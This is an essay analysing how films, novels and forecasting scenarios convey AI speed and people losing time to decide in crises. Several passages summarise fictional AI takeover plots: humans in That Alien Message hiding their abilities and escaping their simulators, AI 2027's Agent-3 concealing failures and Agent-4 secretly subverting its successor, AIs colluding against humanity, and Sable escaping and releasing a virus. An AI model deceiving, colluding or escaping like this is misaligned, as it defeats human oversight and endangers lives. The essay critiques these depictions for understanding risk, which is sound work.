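The flood still only symbolizes the computer's real pace. Films normally run at 24 frames a second, so ten seconds could hold only 240 wars, even with a new one in every frame. Showing all 833,333 of the Machine's options this way would take more than nine and a half hours. The flashing also hides the reasoning. Nobody in the room can examine any of the later wars or ask what the computer assumed about fallout or surrender, and everyone accepts the conclusion with relief. It helps that the audience hoped for this conclusion. *WarGames* is a rare case in which machine speed saves people, since the computer learns in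 a couple of minutes what its owners had failed to learn in decades. But if it had flashed through the same screens and decided that someone could win, the scene would have looked identical until the last line.

### Eight thousand conversations

Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a love story, comes closer than most war films to showing the problem of many agents working at once. Theodore, a lonely writer, falls in love with Samantha, an AI that exists for him only as a voice. Early in the film, when he asks her name, she picks one from a book of 180,000 baby names, which she read in two hundredths of a second.

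Late in Spike Jonze's *Her*, Theodore sits on the steps of a subway station and asks Samantha, his AI operating system, whether she is talking to anyone else. She says she is talking to 8,316 others and, when he asks, that she is in love with 641 of them. Jonze shows commuters passing Theodore, talking to devices of their own, and lets viewers infer the simultaneous conversations without showing computers or a split screen.

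Even if each of Samantha's simultaneous conversations runs at human pace, she gets through an overwhelming 8,316 hours of talk in an hour, more than 11 months without a break. Theodore had taken her attention as evidence that he mattered to her, and now he discovers how much attention she has to give. Few popular films explain this kind of scale so clearly. But the audience still hears just one conversation, and never finds out what the others are about or whether she uses what she learns in one to steer another, which is what a security officer would ask. Jonze plays the revelation for heartbreak, but a small change to the script would make it frightening.

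Before she leaves him, Samantha compares their relationship to a book that she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. The comparison shows the time gap from the machine's point of view without special effects. For a machine that thinks 10 million times faster than a person, a half-second silence between two words would last about 58 days.

### Making humans the fast side

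*That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, leaves out the machine. It imagines an Earth much like ours except that the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, some getting brighter and others dimmer. People work out that about 4.2 million of these changes make up a picture, which takes a month and a half to arrive. The next picture comes ten years later.

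Every available scientist works on the problem in the meantime. After a few more pictures, they have worked out much of the physics of another universe. After millennia, they realise that the pictures are frames of a video in which tentacled aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that Earth is a simulation on the aliens' computer. The aliens aren't very bright, but they could switch the simulation off, so humanity pretends to be stupid, waits, and puts most of its members into cold storage. It then persuades the aliens to connect it to their internet, breaks into their computers and tricks one of them into mixing vials that arrive in the post. The vials produce tiny machines that build better machines. The aliens suspect nothing. All this takes three of their days, or half a billion human years.

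That makes the humans about 61 billion times faster than the aliens, which is about 6,000 times the 10-million-fold advantage that people claim for real hardware. Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024), a YouTube adaptation, lowers the factor to about 3 billion. Its humans live through a million years in barely three alien hours, before the final three days.

The reversal makes a fast mind's behaviour feel reasonable. Readers who might scoff at a computer that outwits its owners in an afternoon can accept a planet of scientists doing the same after a thousand years of thought. They can also see why the fast side would hide its abilities, since they would do the same. Yudkowsky also accounts for the slowness of the physical world. His humans can "finally begin to do things at a reasonable speed" only once the tiny machines exist.

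But the story makes it easy to overlook the humans' advantages other than time. They have a universe to run experiments in and as many computers as they can build, whereas a real AI starts with the hardware its owners supply. The aliens have apparently never dealt with anything like this before, but AI developers can learn from a long series of weaker systems, some of which have misbehaved in public. Some of the humans' deductions are also hard to believe. A video of someone touching a rock probably can't reveal how their species reproduces, however long anyone studies it. Readers also side with the humans, so a takeover that ought to alarm them seems like a well-earned escape.

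Yudkowsky's moral is about the use of evidence rather than speed. He writes that people, even Einstein, come nowhere near making full use of the evidence they have, and that a better mind could learn far more from the same few pictures. His humans win because they are both smarter and faster, and readers can't tell from the story how much each advantage contributed.

### A two-minute film of a railway platform

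Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had been arguing for about 12 years that AI could wipe out humanity, came to prefer a video to a story because he had found that listeners explain away any single story. He now begins by telling people that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so there may one day be digital minds to which humans look as motionless as plants or rocks. He then stops talking and plays a slow-motion film, shot by the photographer Adam Magyar, of people on a railway platform as a train pulls in. The people barely move, so the slight drift of one man's hand is noticeable.

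After the film, Critch asks his listener to picture a year in which AI systems all over the world make decisions at that pace. To them, the year would feel like 10 million years. Humans would stand around like plants, and a machine civilisation might take them apart for their carbon as thoughtlessly as people pull weeds. He adds that this doesn't depend on a single AI being in charge, because an economy of many competing systems would be just as fast.

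Critch said that the film slows people down about 100 times, which is probably too high. Magyar reportedly filmed at 1,300 frames a second, and if the video plays at 50, the factor is 26. The train in a two-minute video would then have stopped in 4.6 seconds, which is more believable than the 1.2 seconds implied by a factor of 100, since a stop that sudden would have thrown everyone on board to the floor. The correction arguably helps Critch, because it means that people already look frozen at about a quarter of the slowdown he had in mind. It also puts the film even further from the factor of 10 million he gives. Slowed down that much, a two-minute film would cover 12 millionths of a second, and nothing in it would appear to move.

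Critch has tried the argument on about 30 people and showed the video to roughly half of them. He reports that everyone seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison with plants, and that those who saw the video spent considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. This is weak evidence, because Critch judged the results himself, knew who had seen the video, and doesn't describe assigning people to the two groups at random. He also didn't measure people's beliefs beforehand or a week later. The video came with about 30 seconds of silence, and that time to think might have had much the same effect with a blank screen.

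### Where the 10 million comes from

The figure of 10 million comes from dividing a processor's clock rate, about a billion ticks a second, by the firing rate of a quick brain cell, about a hundred times a second. Both rates are roughly right, but people dispute whether their ratio describes the speed of thought.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because a chip gets nothing useful done in one clock tick. On an A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A model that does 200 of these in a row needs about 20 milliseconds per token, which is 50 tokens a second. In a comment, the post's author estimates that this is perhaps 20 times as fast as a person types.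 The post concludes that the AI models of its day did not, in any meaningful sense, think faster than people. They were much better at doing many things at once, since a chip can work on many requests in the same 20 milliseconds.

These numbers describe chips from 2020 and 2022, so they are not a guide to the speed of AI in 2026, though the reasoning is less dated. Each token depends on the ones before it, so adding chips lets a company serve more users but doesn't necessarily make any one answer arrive sooner.

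An engineer who works on AI chips replied to the post that physics allows a much faster machine. He said a model could run about a million times faster than a brain if each of its connections had its own circuit. He estimated that a model like GPT-3.5 built this way would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. The post's author answered that signals take time to cross that much silicon, even at the speed of light, and the engineer proposed splitting the work among thousands of smaller chips with optical links between them. But he didn't expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon would earn more if many slower systems shared it.

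In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares do the division more cautiously, allowing 1,000 operations for each firing of a brain cell, and arrive at 10,000. Their critics think 1,000 operations is far too few. Their defenders answer that most of a brain cell's work, however much there is, can happen in parallel, so only the number of steps that must happen in sequence matters. The question remains unsettled, partly because nobody knows exactly what a brain cell computes.

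| Speed-up factor | Where it comes from | What one second becomes | Words needed to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A language model's output against a person's typing, on older chips | 20 seconds | 83 |
| 26 | Magyar's film, at its likely true speed | 26 seconds | 108 |
| 100 | The factor Critch gave for the film | 1 minute 40 seconds | 417 |
| 10,000 | Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate | 2 hours 47 minutes | 42,000 |
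| 10 million | Transistors against brain cells | 116 days | 42 million |
| 61 billion | Three alien days as half a billion human years | About 1,900 years | 254 billion |

People who think a speedup of 10 million is absurd for a whole mind often add that 100 would be enough. A machine thinking 100 times faster than a person would do 400 hours of thinking, or ten working weeks, in a four-hour afternoon. This seems right to me for planning and argument, and it suggests that storytellers have been choosing speeds that are too high. A second at 100 times human speed takes about 417 words to tell, little more than a page, so a novelist could narrate every moment of it without exaggeration, though hardly any do.

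### Quick minds in a slow world

An AI that thinks quickly still has to act through slower machines and people. Suppose an AI takes over a military drone and makes decisions 100 times faster than the pilot did. The drone still needs time to turn, aim, fly to a new position, refuel and reload. Making it move 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, and the airframe would break up long before it reached that speed. People are even slower, and an AI that needs someone to sign a form or mix chemicals has to wait for that person to do it. It also may not detect plans that people make in a room with no electronics. Critch's film shows how slow people look to a fast observer, but it leaves out these limits and doesn't show how slow a crane or a cement mixer would look.

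Speed still helps with some of this. If people were competing with a machine that thinks 100 times faster, they would have less than four days to think for every year of thinking the machine did, and keeping secrets would only partly make up for that. The machine could also talk to thousands of people at once, giving each its full attention, and hire some of them to do physical work. *Her* would then be a better guide to the danger than *The Terminator*, because one slow person delays a plan far less when 8,315 others are also working on it.

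Another complaint is that showing how fast an AI is doesn't show what kind of mind it has. A person who thought 100 times faster would still want what people want. Critch's comparison with plants assumes that the machine cares no more about humans than a builder cares about weeds, but the film gives no reason to expect that. The film also encourages people to imagine an AI as a sped-up human, when the real system may sort the world into categories that no human uses. Most of the fiction does the same. The Machine agonises over its friends, Samantha falls in love, and *That Alien Message* uses actual humans. Vinge comes closest to portraying an alien mind, but even that mind can find humans amusing.

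Physical delays are also less reassuring when people are competing with one another. If a system is slow because it waits for people, its owner can speed it up by consulting them less often. Other things being equal, an army or a company that lets its machines decide will move faster than a rival that requires human approval at every step. The slowness of people would then protect them only while everyone involved agreed to wait.

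## How do stories show people losing the time to decide?

Many stories follow the people who have to respond to an attack, so that the audience feels their time to decide running out. The time pressure doesn't have to come from a fast machine. Of the five examples here, only *Artificial Escalation*, a 2023 short film, involves AI. *Fail-Safe*, a novel later made into a film, and the novel *Level 7* are about automation, meaning equipment that follows rules its builders fixed in advance. In the film *A House of Dynamite* and Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, a missile's flight time sets the deadline.

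### A telephone call at full length

Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler published *Fail-Safe* in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. In the novel, an electronic component fails, and a group of American bombers receives an order to attack Moscow. Sidney Lumet's 1964 film is set almost entirely in command rooms, a bunker under the White House and one cockpit, and has no musical score.

Lumet lets the important conversations run at their natural length. Criterion's *Fail Safe*, an essay on the film, suggests that the tensest scene may be the president's telephone call to the Soviet premier. The president's interpreter, Buck, sits across the table from him, and the camera neither moves nor cuts away. Buck has to translate each sentence, so the audience waits with the president to learn how the premier has reacted. The scene lasts as long as the call, and the bombers get closer to Moscow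 while Buck translates. CBS broadcast a new version live in April 2000, so the actors couldn't stop and redo a scene.

*Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, an online essay about the two films, points out that Lumet's characters complain about machines working too fast for people to check. In *Fail-Safe*, however, only the fault itself happens quickly. A bomber takes far longer than a missile to reach Moscow, so people have a fairly long time to decide, but almost nothing they decide has any effect. The president finds that he can't use the time. The pilots have learned to ignore anyone who tries to talk them out of an attack, because the voice could be an enemy's trick. One pilot flies on even after his wife begs him over the radio to turn back.

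The president has one effective choice left. To convince the Soviet Union that the destruction of Moscow was an accident, he orders an American bomber to destroy New York, where his wife is staying.

### Pressing buttons in *Level 7*

Mordecai Roshwald's *Level 7* (1959) gives its main character little to do. The novel is the diary of X-127, an officer who lives deep underground and whose job is to launch his country's missiles by pressing buttons. The war lasts two hours and 58 minutes. According to *AI and Armageddon*, a post on a personal blog, about a dozen missiles launch by accident, the other side's equipment retaliates automatically, and the exchange continues until it has devastated the whole world. X-127 presses his buttons when he is supposed to and later wonders why anyone needed him.

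The diary suits this plot because it shows a person who is present throughout the war and has no influence on it. X-127 has time to write at length about his feelings, but he never has a decision to make. None of the machinery is intelligent or needs to be. Three hours would have been long enough for the two governments to talk if their automatic systems had waited.

### The same 18 minutes, three times

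In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a missile will reach Chicago in 18 minutes, and nobody finds out who launched it. Bigelow shows those minutes three times (DiLillo, 2025, *Unlock the Ending of A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE*). We see them first from the White House Situation Room, then from Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, and finally from beside the president. Two interceptors fail to stop the missile, and an aide tells his colleagues that such interceptors work only slightly more than half the time in tests.

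A storyteller has to present simultaneous events one after another, so it makes sense to go back to the start for each room. In the first two acts, the president is only a voice on a bad line. The sound designer deliberately made him hard to hear, so the audience has as much trouble as the officials in picking out what matters. Viewers hear shouts over a phone in the second act and learn the reason in the third, when they see the secretary of defence walk off a roof. But this only works with a few rooms. A film that gave 18 minutes to each of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face break-in would last 15 days.

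Netflix Tudum's *The Filmmaking Team of A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE* (2025) describes the film as following events in real time, which is nearly true. In the Motion Picture Association's *Editor Kirk Baxter on Syncing Three POVs Down to the Second*, Baxter says that he used the same recording of the countdown in all three acts, like a metronome. When he found that the secretary's walk across the roof took longer than the phone call he had already edited, he lengthened the pauses in the call. Where exact timing and emotion conflicted, Bigelow preferred emotion. No Film School's *'A House of Dynamite' Has Two Bothersome Writing Issues* describes the first act as by far the tensest, perhaps because the countdown repeats and viewers of the later acts already know how far it will get.

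The film doesn't need AI to show a president running out of time to decide, because missiles already arrive so quickly. Noah Oppenheim, who wrote the script, told Netflix Tudum that a missile from the Pacific would arrive in under 30 minutes, and one from a submarine off the American coast in 10 to 12. A former secretary of defence told him that presidents never practise for this. Tracy Letts, who plays the general in charge of Strategic Command, said that the real staff there run about 400 simulations a year. The president, who alone has the authority to launch, is therefore the least prepared, and may have three or four minutes to decide.

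### Seventy-two minutes in print

In *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), the American journalist Annie Jacobsen follows a fictional nuclear war minute by minute, drawing on interviews with former officials and weapons experts. North Korea launches a missile at Washington, and American satellites detect it within seconds. The president has about six minutes to choose a response. The missiles he sends at North Korea fly over Russia, whose leaders think they are under attack and launch their own. The war ends 72 minutes after it began.

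The times let readers who know nothing about command procedures see how little time there is and how much of it each delay uses up. When American officials can't get through to Moscow, for example, readers know how few minutes are left before it will be too late. But Jacobsen also has to explain what a warning satellite does and where the procedures came from, so she keeps stopping the action. These pauses, in Genette's sense of the term, make the book take many hours to read. Readers therefore have plenty of time to understand events, which the characters don't, and they may come away thinking that a president could follow them as clearly as they did.

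### Advice that sounds like an order

*Artificial Escalation* is a film from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. In the film, the United States and China have both put AI into the systems that control their nuclear forces, partly to give commanders more time, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023). The film's web page explains that in a crisis the commanders find they have less time, because everything happens faster.

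The Future of Life Institute also published a detailed backstory, which gives the time of each event on 26 October 2032. The American AI is called TLDR, after "too long; didn't read", and China has a similar one. At 2:18 a.m. in the western United States, a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR gives Taiwan's commanders a list of options, and they choose to shoot the drone down. China responds with an AI hacking program, which goes further than anyone intended and gets into America's nuclear command system.

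The backstory lists five events between 2:28:13 and 2:28:37, and no person decides on any of them. Each side's software detects the other side going on alert and raises its own alert level. China's missiles start to move and its systems start sending false data, which confuses TLDR. Minutes later, Chinese commanders are still trying to work out why their own forces are mobilising. They accept both of the recommendations their AI makes.

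Under one of these recommendations, small underwater drones move closer to American submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The USS *Nebraska* detects a drone and fires a decoy torpedo. The drone, trained only to follow from a distance, tries to dodge, then destroys itself to avoid capture, and the explosion sinks the submarine. Nobody ordered this, and Chinese commanders don't know it has happened. The story then slows to human pace. American officials argue over a response and decide to sabotage some of China's missiles. Taiwan fires 34 conventional cruise missiles, and China can't tell that they aren't nuclear. China launches its nuclear missiles at 3:51, and the United States launches at 3:55.

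The crisis lasts 97 minutes, but the burst of machine activity takes up only 24 seconds. Most of the rest shows people agreeing with computers. When TLDR recommends the second-highest level of military alert, the commanders accept the recommendation as if it were an order. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article describes this as the most realistic way to lose control of AI, with people handing control over willingly and believing that they still have it. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, similarly told TIME that "nominal human involvement" doesn't guarantee meaningful control.

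This is a useful addition to the usual uprising story, but the backstory makes it hard to judge how much danger comes from AI. It includes choices that would be dangerous even if every adviser in the story were human. The United States has given Taiwan missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and has refused to let anyone inspect them. China has switched to launching its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, and the two governments have no reliable way to talk to each other.

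### Two fictional wars over Taiwan

Researchers also write this kind of story. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) uses two short scenarios to test an idea that the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s. When two countries can destroy each other, neither dares to start an all-out war, so both may feel safer starting small ones. The usual reading of this paradox is that the small wars will stay small. Johnson favours a rival reading, in which every small clash carries some risk of nuclear war that neither side can remove.

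His main example is the "flash war" of 2030. Tension over Taiwan has led the American and Chinese governments to rush their AI advisers, called SPRS and SIAS respectively, into service before testing is finished.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese robot vessel on a spying mission and sinks it |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations push events past the point at which Beijing had planned to act |
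| 07:15 | Hackers break into American and Taiwanese military systems, and Chinese mobile nuclear launchers start to move |
| 07:20 | SPRS recommends a show of force |
| 07:25 | The White House approves a flight by an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports a rise in American military communications |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises its assessment of the risk of an American strike |
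| 07:45 | SIAS recommends a limited, non-nuclear attack on American forces, for example on Guam |
| 07:50 | Chinese leaders authorise the attack |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns Washington and recommends a limited nuclear response |

The nuclear recommendation comes 85 minutes after the collision. Johnson calls this "hyper-speed warfare", but no two entries are less than five minutes apart. The White House approves the bomber flight five minutes after SPRS suggests a show of force, and Chinese leaders take five minutes to approve their attack. Leaders on both sides can keep up with the advice, but they don't have time to find out whether it is right. The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions of people before both sides agree to stop.

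The other scenario has no clock and gives the machines more freedom. China invades Taiwan with the help of drones called Little Dragons. The drones learn that an American aircraft carrier is approaching, but they are short of power and too far away to contact their controllers, so they decide on their own to attack it. The United States responds by bombing a Chinese naval base that also houses China's nuclear submarines. Beijing thinks the Americans are trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, so it attacks bases in Japan and Guam and, at the same time, sets off a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii as a warning. People still make the decision to use the nuclear weapon, although it was the drones' decision that widened the war.

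Johnson thinks fiction is useful because other methods depend too much on the past. Statistical models need data and theories of war need historical cases, but no two nuclear powers have ever fought a war with AI. A writer can combine existing technology and established theory with imagination, and readers can then ask what would have happened if one assumption had been different. Johnson thinks this helps officials notice their own biases and design better war games. He doesn't claim that fiction predicts anything, and he admits that nobody can prove a scenario wrong, that authors rarely think about how their wars would end, and that they tend to treat new technology as magic.

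But Johnson goes too far when he also concludes that his scenarios support his reading of the paradox, because he chose their assumptions and endings. A writer with the opposite view could have had SIAS recommend waiting at 07:45, and the war would have stayed small. The scenarios show how a small clash could lead to nuclear war, which is useful to someone designing a war game. They don't show how likely that is, which is what the two readings disagree about.

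### Speeding up a slow crisis

Writers can stretch a moment to show what a machine does in it, but they shorten crises that unfold too slowly for a story. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that fiction "compresses time" so that readers can see how escalation works without paperwork and procedure hiding it.

The essay includes a short story about a naval incident. The sensors on a patrol craft mistake a mechanical shock for an attack, and a flare looks like the flash of a weapon. An AI model wrongly combines unrelated data and produces a confidence score of 92%. Senior leaders treat the score as a fact. Their staff leave out the caveats to keep reports short and quick, and anyone who objects seems to be wasting time. In a real government, these steps might be spread over days of meetings and memos, with much unrelated business in between. When a writer puts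 them side by side, readers can see how each one leads to the next.

Shortening the crisis also removes the uneventful hours, when somebody could most easily have asked for the original sensor data. Escalation can then seem unstoppable even though the people involved had many chances to stop it. The shortening may also confuse readers about machine speed, because a week of meetings and 24 seconds of software activity can each fill one page. Unless the writer gives the times, readers can't tell which crisis was fast.

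### When nobody decides

These methods work well because actors can show how pressure affects people. But they build towards a moment when someone has to choose. Lumet's president chooses to destroy New York, and Johnson's Chinese leaders authorise an attack. In the flash war that many people fear, no such moment comes. *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, a Strategist article about Australia's armed forces, warns that speed and uncertainty can cause escalation without any deliberate choice. If a full-length film showed this accurately, the war might end while the characters were still asking what was happening, and few people would watch it to the end.

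Bigelow comes close to leaving out the decision. Her president reads out the code that proves who he is, and the film ends before the audience learns what he orders. Many viewers were furious, and Palat writes in *A House of Dynamite’s ending is either brilliant or infuriating* that it felt like a cop-out. Dan Karbler, the film's military adviser, told 404 Media that the film-makers wanted people to leave with questions. The complaints suggest that audiences strongly expect a person to choose, though angry social media posts aren't a representative sample. The choice still belongs to the president, however, and everything in the film depends on it.

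She also leaves out the explosion. *A radical act of cinematic restraint* (Faux, 2025) compares the ending with the flash to white in *Threads* (1984) and the silence at the end of *On the Beach* (1959), and argues that any picture of total destruction would be false. Two readers commented below the article that an explosion is just audible under the closing credits. In *Fail Safe*, Lumet shows ordinary people in New York and freezes the picture at the moment the bomb goes off.

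Cutting straight to the aftermath is a better way to show that nobody decided. Johnson's timetable stops with the recommendation from SPRS, and in the next sentence the nuclear exchange is already over. He states at the start that leaders on both sides authorised it, but he never shows the Americans doing so. Investigators then try to work out what happened, but the designers can't explain the AI's reasoning and nobody has kept proper records. In the Lowy Institute story, the narrator jumps ahead by years to a time when everyone knows about the flare and the mismatched data.

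In Johnson's aftermath, the investigators have so little evidence that readers learn almost nothing about what went wrong inside the machines. The Lowy Institute's aftermath explains the mistake so neatly that readers may think any sensible officer would have spotted it. The flash crash inquiry fell between the two, finding the main causes but not every step.

A story can also leave the decision with a person but show that it means very little. In a story on The Cove, a website for Australian soldiers, an officer gets 90 seconds to approve an attack that an AI model has recommended. Analysts in another country's forces, none of whom the officer has met, spent 16 hours studying the target. The officer can refuse, but has no good way of deciding whether to.

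A writer can also place the important choice before the crisis. In the Future of Life Institute backstory, the head of a fictional arms company pitches TLDR to an American military committee on 25 March 2027, and the committee's leaders agree to buy it. The war is still more than five years away, and nobody at the meeting has to decide in a hurry.

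## Do dated scenarios explain the pace of AI better than novels do?

The backstory to *Artificial Escalation* times some events to the second because its war is over in 97 minutes. Showing how quickly AI itself improves takes months or years of story time. Novelists and film-makers usually cover that improvement in a phrase, such as Skynet's "geometric rate" of learning. A scenario is a narrative of a possible future, usually dated, written to inform readers and not only to entertain them. It has room to describe the steps by which AI improves.

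### OpenBrain and its agents

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland was a top-ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's drafts to make them readable. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They also used about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and comments from more than 100 readers.

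To avoid singling out a real company, the team invented OpenBrain, which leads the field, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AIs to help develop the next. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-3, which follows in March, writes code better than any person and sometimes covers up its failures. Agent-4 arrives in September and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Agent-3 finds signs of sabotage, a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

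Readers then choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The United States and China build swarms of drones and new missiles but never fight, because their AIs strike a deal with each other under cover of a peace agreement. In 2030 the AI that results from the deal wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, which the team wrote second, people stay in control. *AI 202X*, a forum post about a game based on the scenario, quotes the team's admission that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about keeping an AI to its makers' aims.

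The story has footnotes, charts and optional boxes, and separate papers give the forecasts behind it. The boxes are pauses in Genette's sense, like Jacobsen's explanations of warning satellites, but readers can leave them closed.

### One entry a month

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the pace of AI by how many times faster OpenBrain improves its methods with help from AI than without it. I'll call this ratio the research multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

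| Entry | Newest AI | Research multiplier | Ordinary research done in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 6 weeks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 3 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 4 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 10 months |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | About 2 years |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | About 4 years |

The entries become more frequent as the multiplier rises. Five cover mid-2025 to the end of 2026, roughly one every four months, and from January 2027 there is one a month. This gives readers a sense of acceleration before they look at any numbers, but it understates the change. Four months at a multiplier of 1.5 contain six months of ordinary research, whereas September 2027 alone contains 50. To keep the amount of research per entry constant, the scenario would by then have needed a new entry every three or four days.

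The entries are densest in the months when people still have decisions to make, then thin out again. In the race ending, 2028, 2029 and 2030 have one entry each, although the AIs are faster than ever. By mid-2028, Agent-5's copies have been through a century of their own time in six months, which the scenario covers in a single sentence. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that by October 2027 in the scenario they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

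The scenario also separates how fast an AI works from how fast research advances, which films tend to merge. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues count as 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than a person. That is the labour of 1.5 million top coders, but it makes research only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and each extra coder adds less than the one before. I don't know of a novel that makes this distinction, which matters a great deal for working out how much a fast AI would change.

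Most readers can picture the pace of AI more easily from the experience of OpenBrain's staff than from a time given in microseconds. The staff go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of progress. When they propose an idea, an AI often replies with a report showing that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

Some of the figures in AI 2027 are less exact than they look. It describes OpenBrain's planned training run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations as a thousand times larger than GPT-4's, but by its own figure for GPT-4 the run is 500 times larger. A more serious problem is that the team thinks the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which would shorten the year to ten weeks or stretch it to five years. A monthly diary can't show that range, so it appears in an expandable box that many readers will never open.

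In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI risk, Lifland defends the scenario's detail. He accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it is worth working through specific possibilities even when each one is unlikely. However, detail can make a story feel more likely than it is.

### Sums that people get wrong

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate something that keeps doubling, and psychologists have documented it since the 1970s. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. That was METR's recent trend for coding tasks when *AI 2027* came out. After a year at this rate, the AI can do eight-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain another seven hours each year will predict 22 hours after three years. The right answer is 512 hours, or about 13 working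 weeks.

*AI 2027* states how advanced AI is at each date, so readers don't have to do this calculation. The growth it describes is also faster than steady doubling, because the AIs help with the research and each doubling takes less time than the last. But reading the results may not make people better at projecting growth themselves. Researchers have tested how warnings about extinction affect opinion, but nobody seems to have tested whether a scenario corrects the bias. A simple test would give one group the scenario and another the trend alone, then ask both to extend a curve they hadn't seen.

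People who follow AI closely may not need their expectations raised. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasters who expected bigger gains on standard tests than AI made. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) mentions one such survey. Respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and the best AI reached 81%. The same people predicted only about half of what AI companies would earn. Because they erred in both directions, a scenario that simply raised everyone's expectations would make some of their forecasts worse.

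### Sable has no timetable

Yudkowsky and Soares put a different kind of story at the centre of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on a huge number of chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Sable thinks in a form that its makers can't read, and it starts planning how to get free of them. Copies of it escape, acquire money and find people to work for them. Sable then releases a virus that causes cancer. The survivors depend on AI to find treatments, so they give it more and more computing power, until it no longer needs them.

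The two writers present Sable's story as one possible route to extinction, not as a forecast. They think extinction is easy to predict if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) with anything like present methods, but that the route and the date are hard to predict. Similarly, anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without being able to predict the path of each molecule. The story is meant to help people picture an argument that the rest of the book makes in general terms, and the writers would not consider that argument refuted even if every event in the story turned out to be wrong.

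Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy", which makes the scenario much more useful than Sable's story for learning about pace. Like the simulated gunfights in *Person of Interest*, Sable's story shows how much an AI might do in a short time, in this case one night. It doesn't show how many years people have left or what they should expect to see first.

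The plot of a story about an AI that nobody can understand is also hard to explain. In 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, released a video that adapts Sable's story. One viewer praised the production but couldn't tell why the virus stopped after killing 10% of people, or what Sable was doing in the section on extinction. The viewer added that if the point was that nobody would know, the film should have made that clear.

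### Ten million views

Far more people have probably come across *AI 2027* on YouTube than on its own website. 80,000 Hours adapted it first, in *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video of a little over half an hour released on 9 July 2025. The producers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reported 8.9 million by Christmas Eve, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) put the total above 10 million in March 2026.

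The average view covered 29% of the video's running time, so at most about three in ten views can have reached the end. The real share was probably lower, since many people must have stopped partway through. Because the video follows the scenario's order, most of its 10 million views presumably stopped before the endings, and many before the months in which everything speeds up.

The text has no named human characters, only figures such as the President and the safety team, whereas in the video Aric Floyd, a former actor, talks directly to the viewer. He uses blocks to show how much computing power goes into each AI, and when he gets to Agent-0 he says they don't have enough blocks. This demonstration takes a few seconds and may be the clearest picture of exponential growth in either version. One person who had already read the scenario commented under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*,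 the post that announced the channel, that the video affected them more than the text had.

In the same discussion, the channel's makers said they had opened with a story because it would appeal to people who didn't yet know or trust them. They thought an abstract case for existential risk would depend more on trust. A commenter argued instead that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than a model whose assumptions and alternatives are stated openly. The makers are probably right that a story gets people to start watching, but the commenter is probably right that an open model should do more to persuade them after that.

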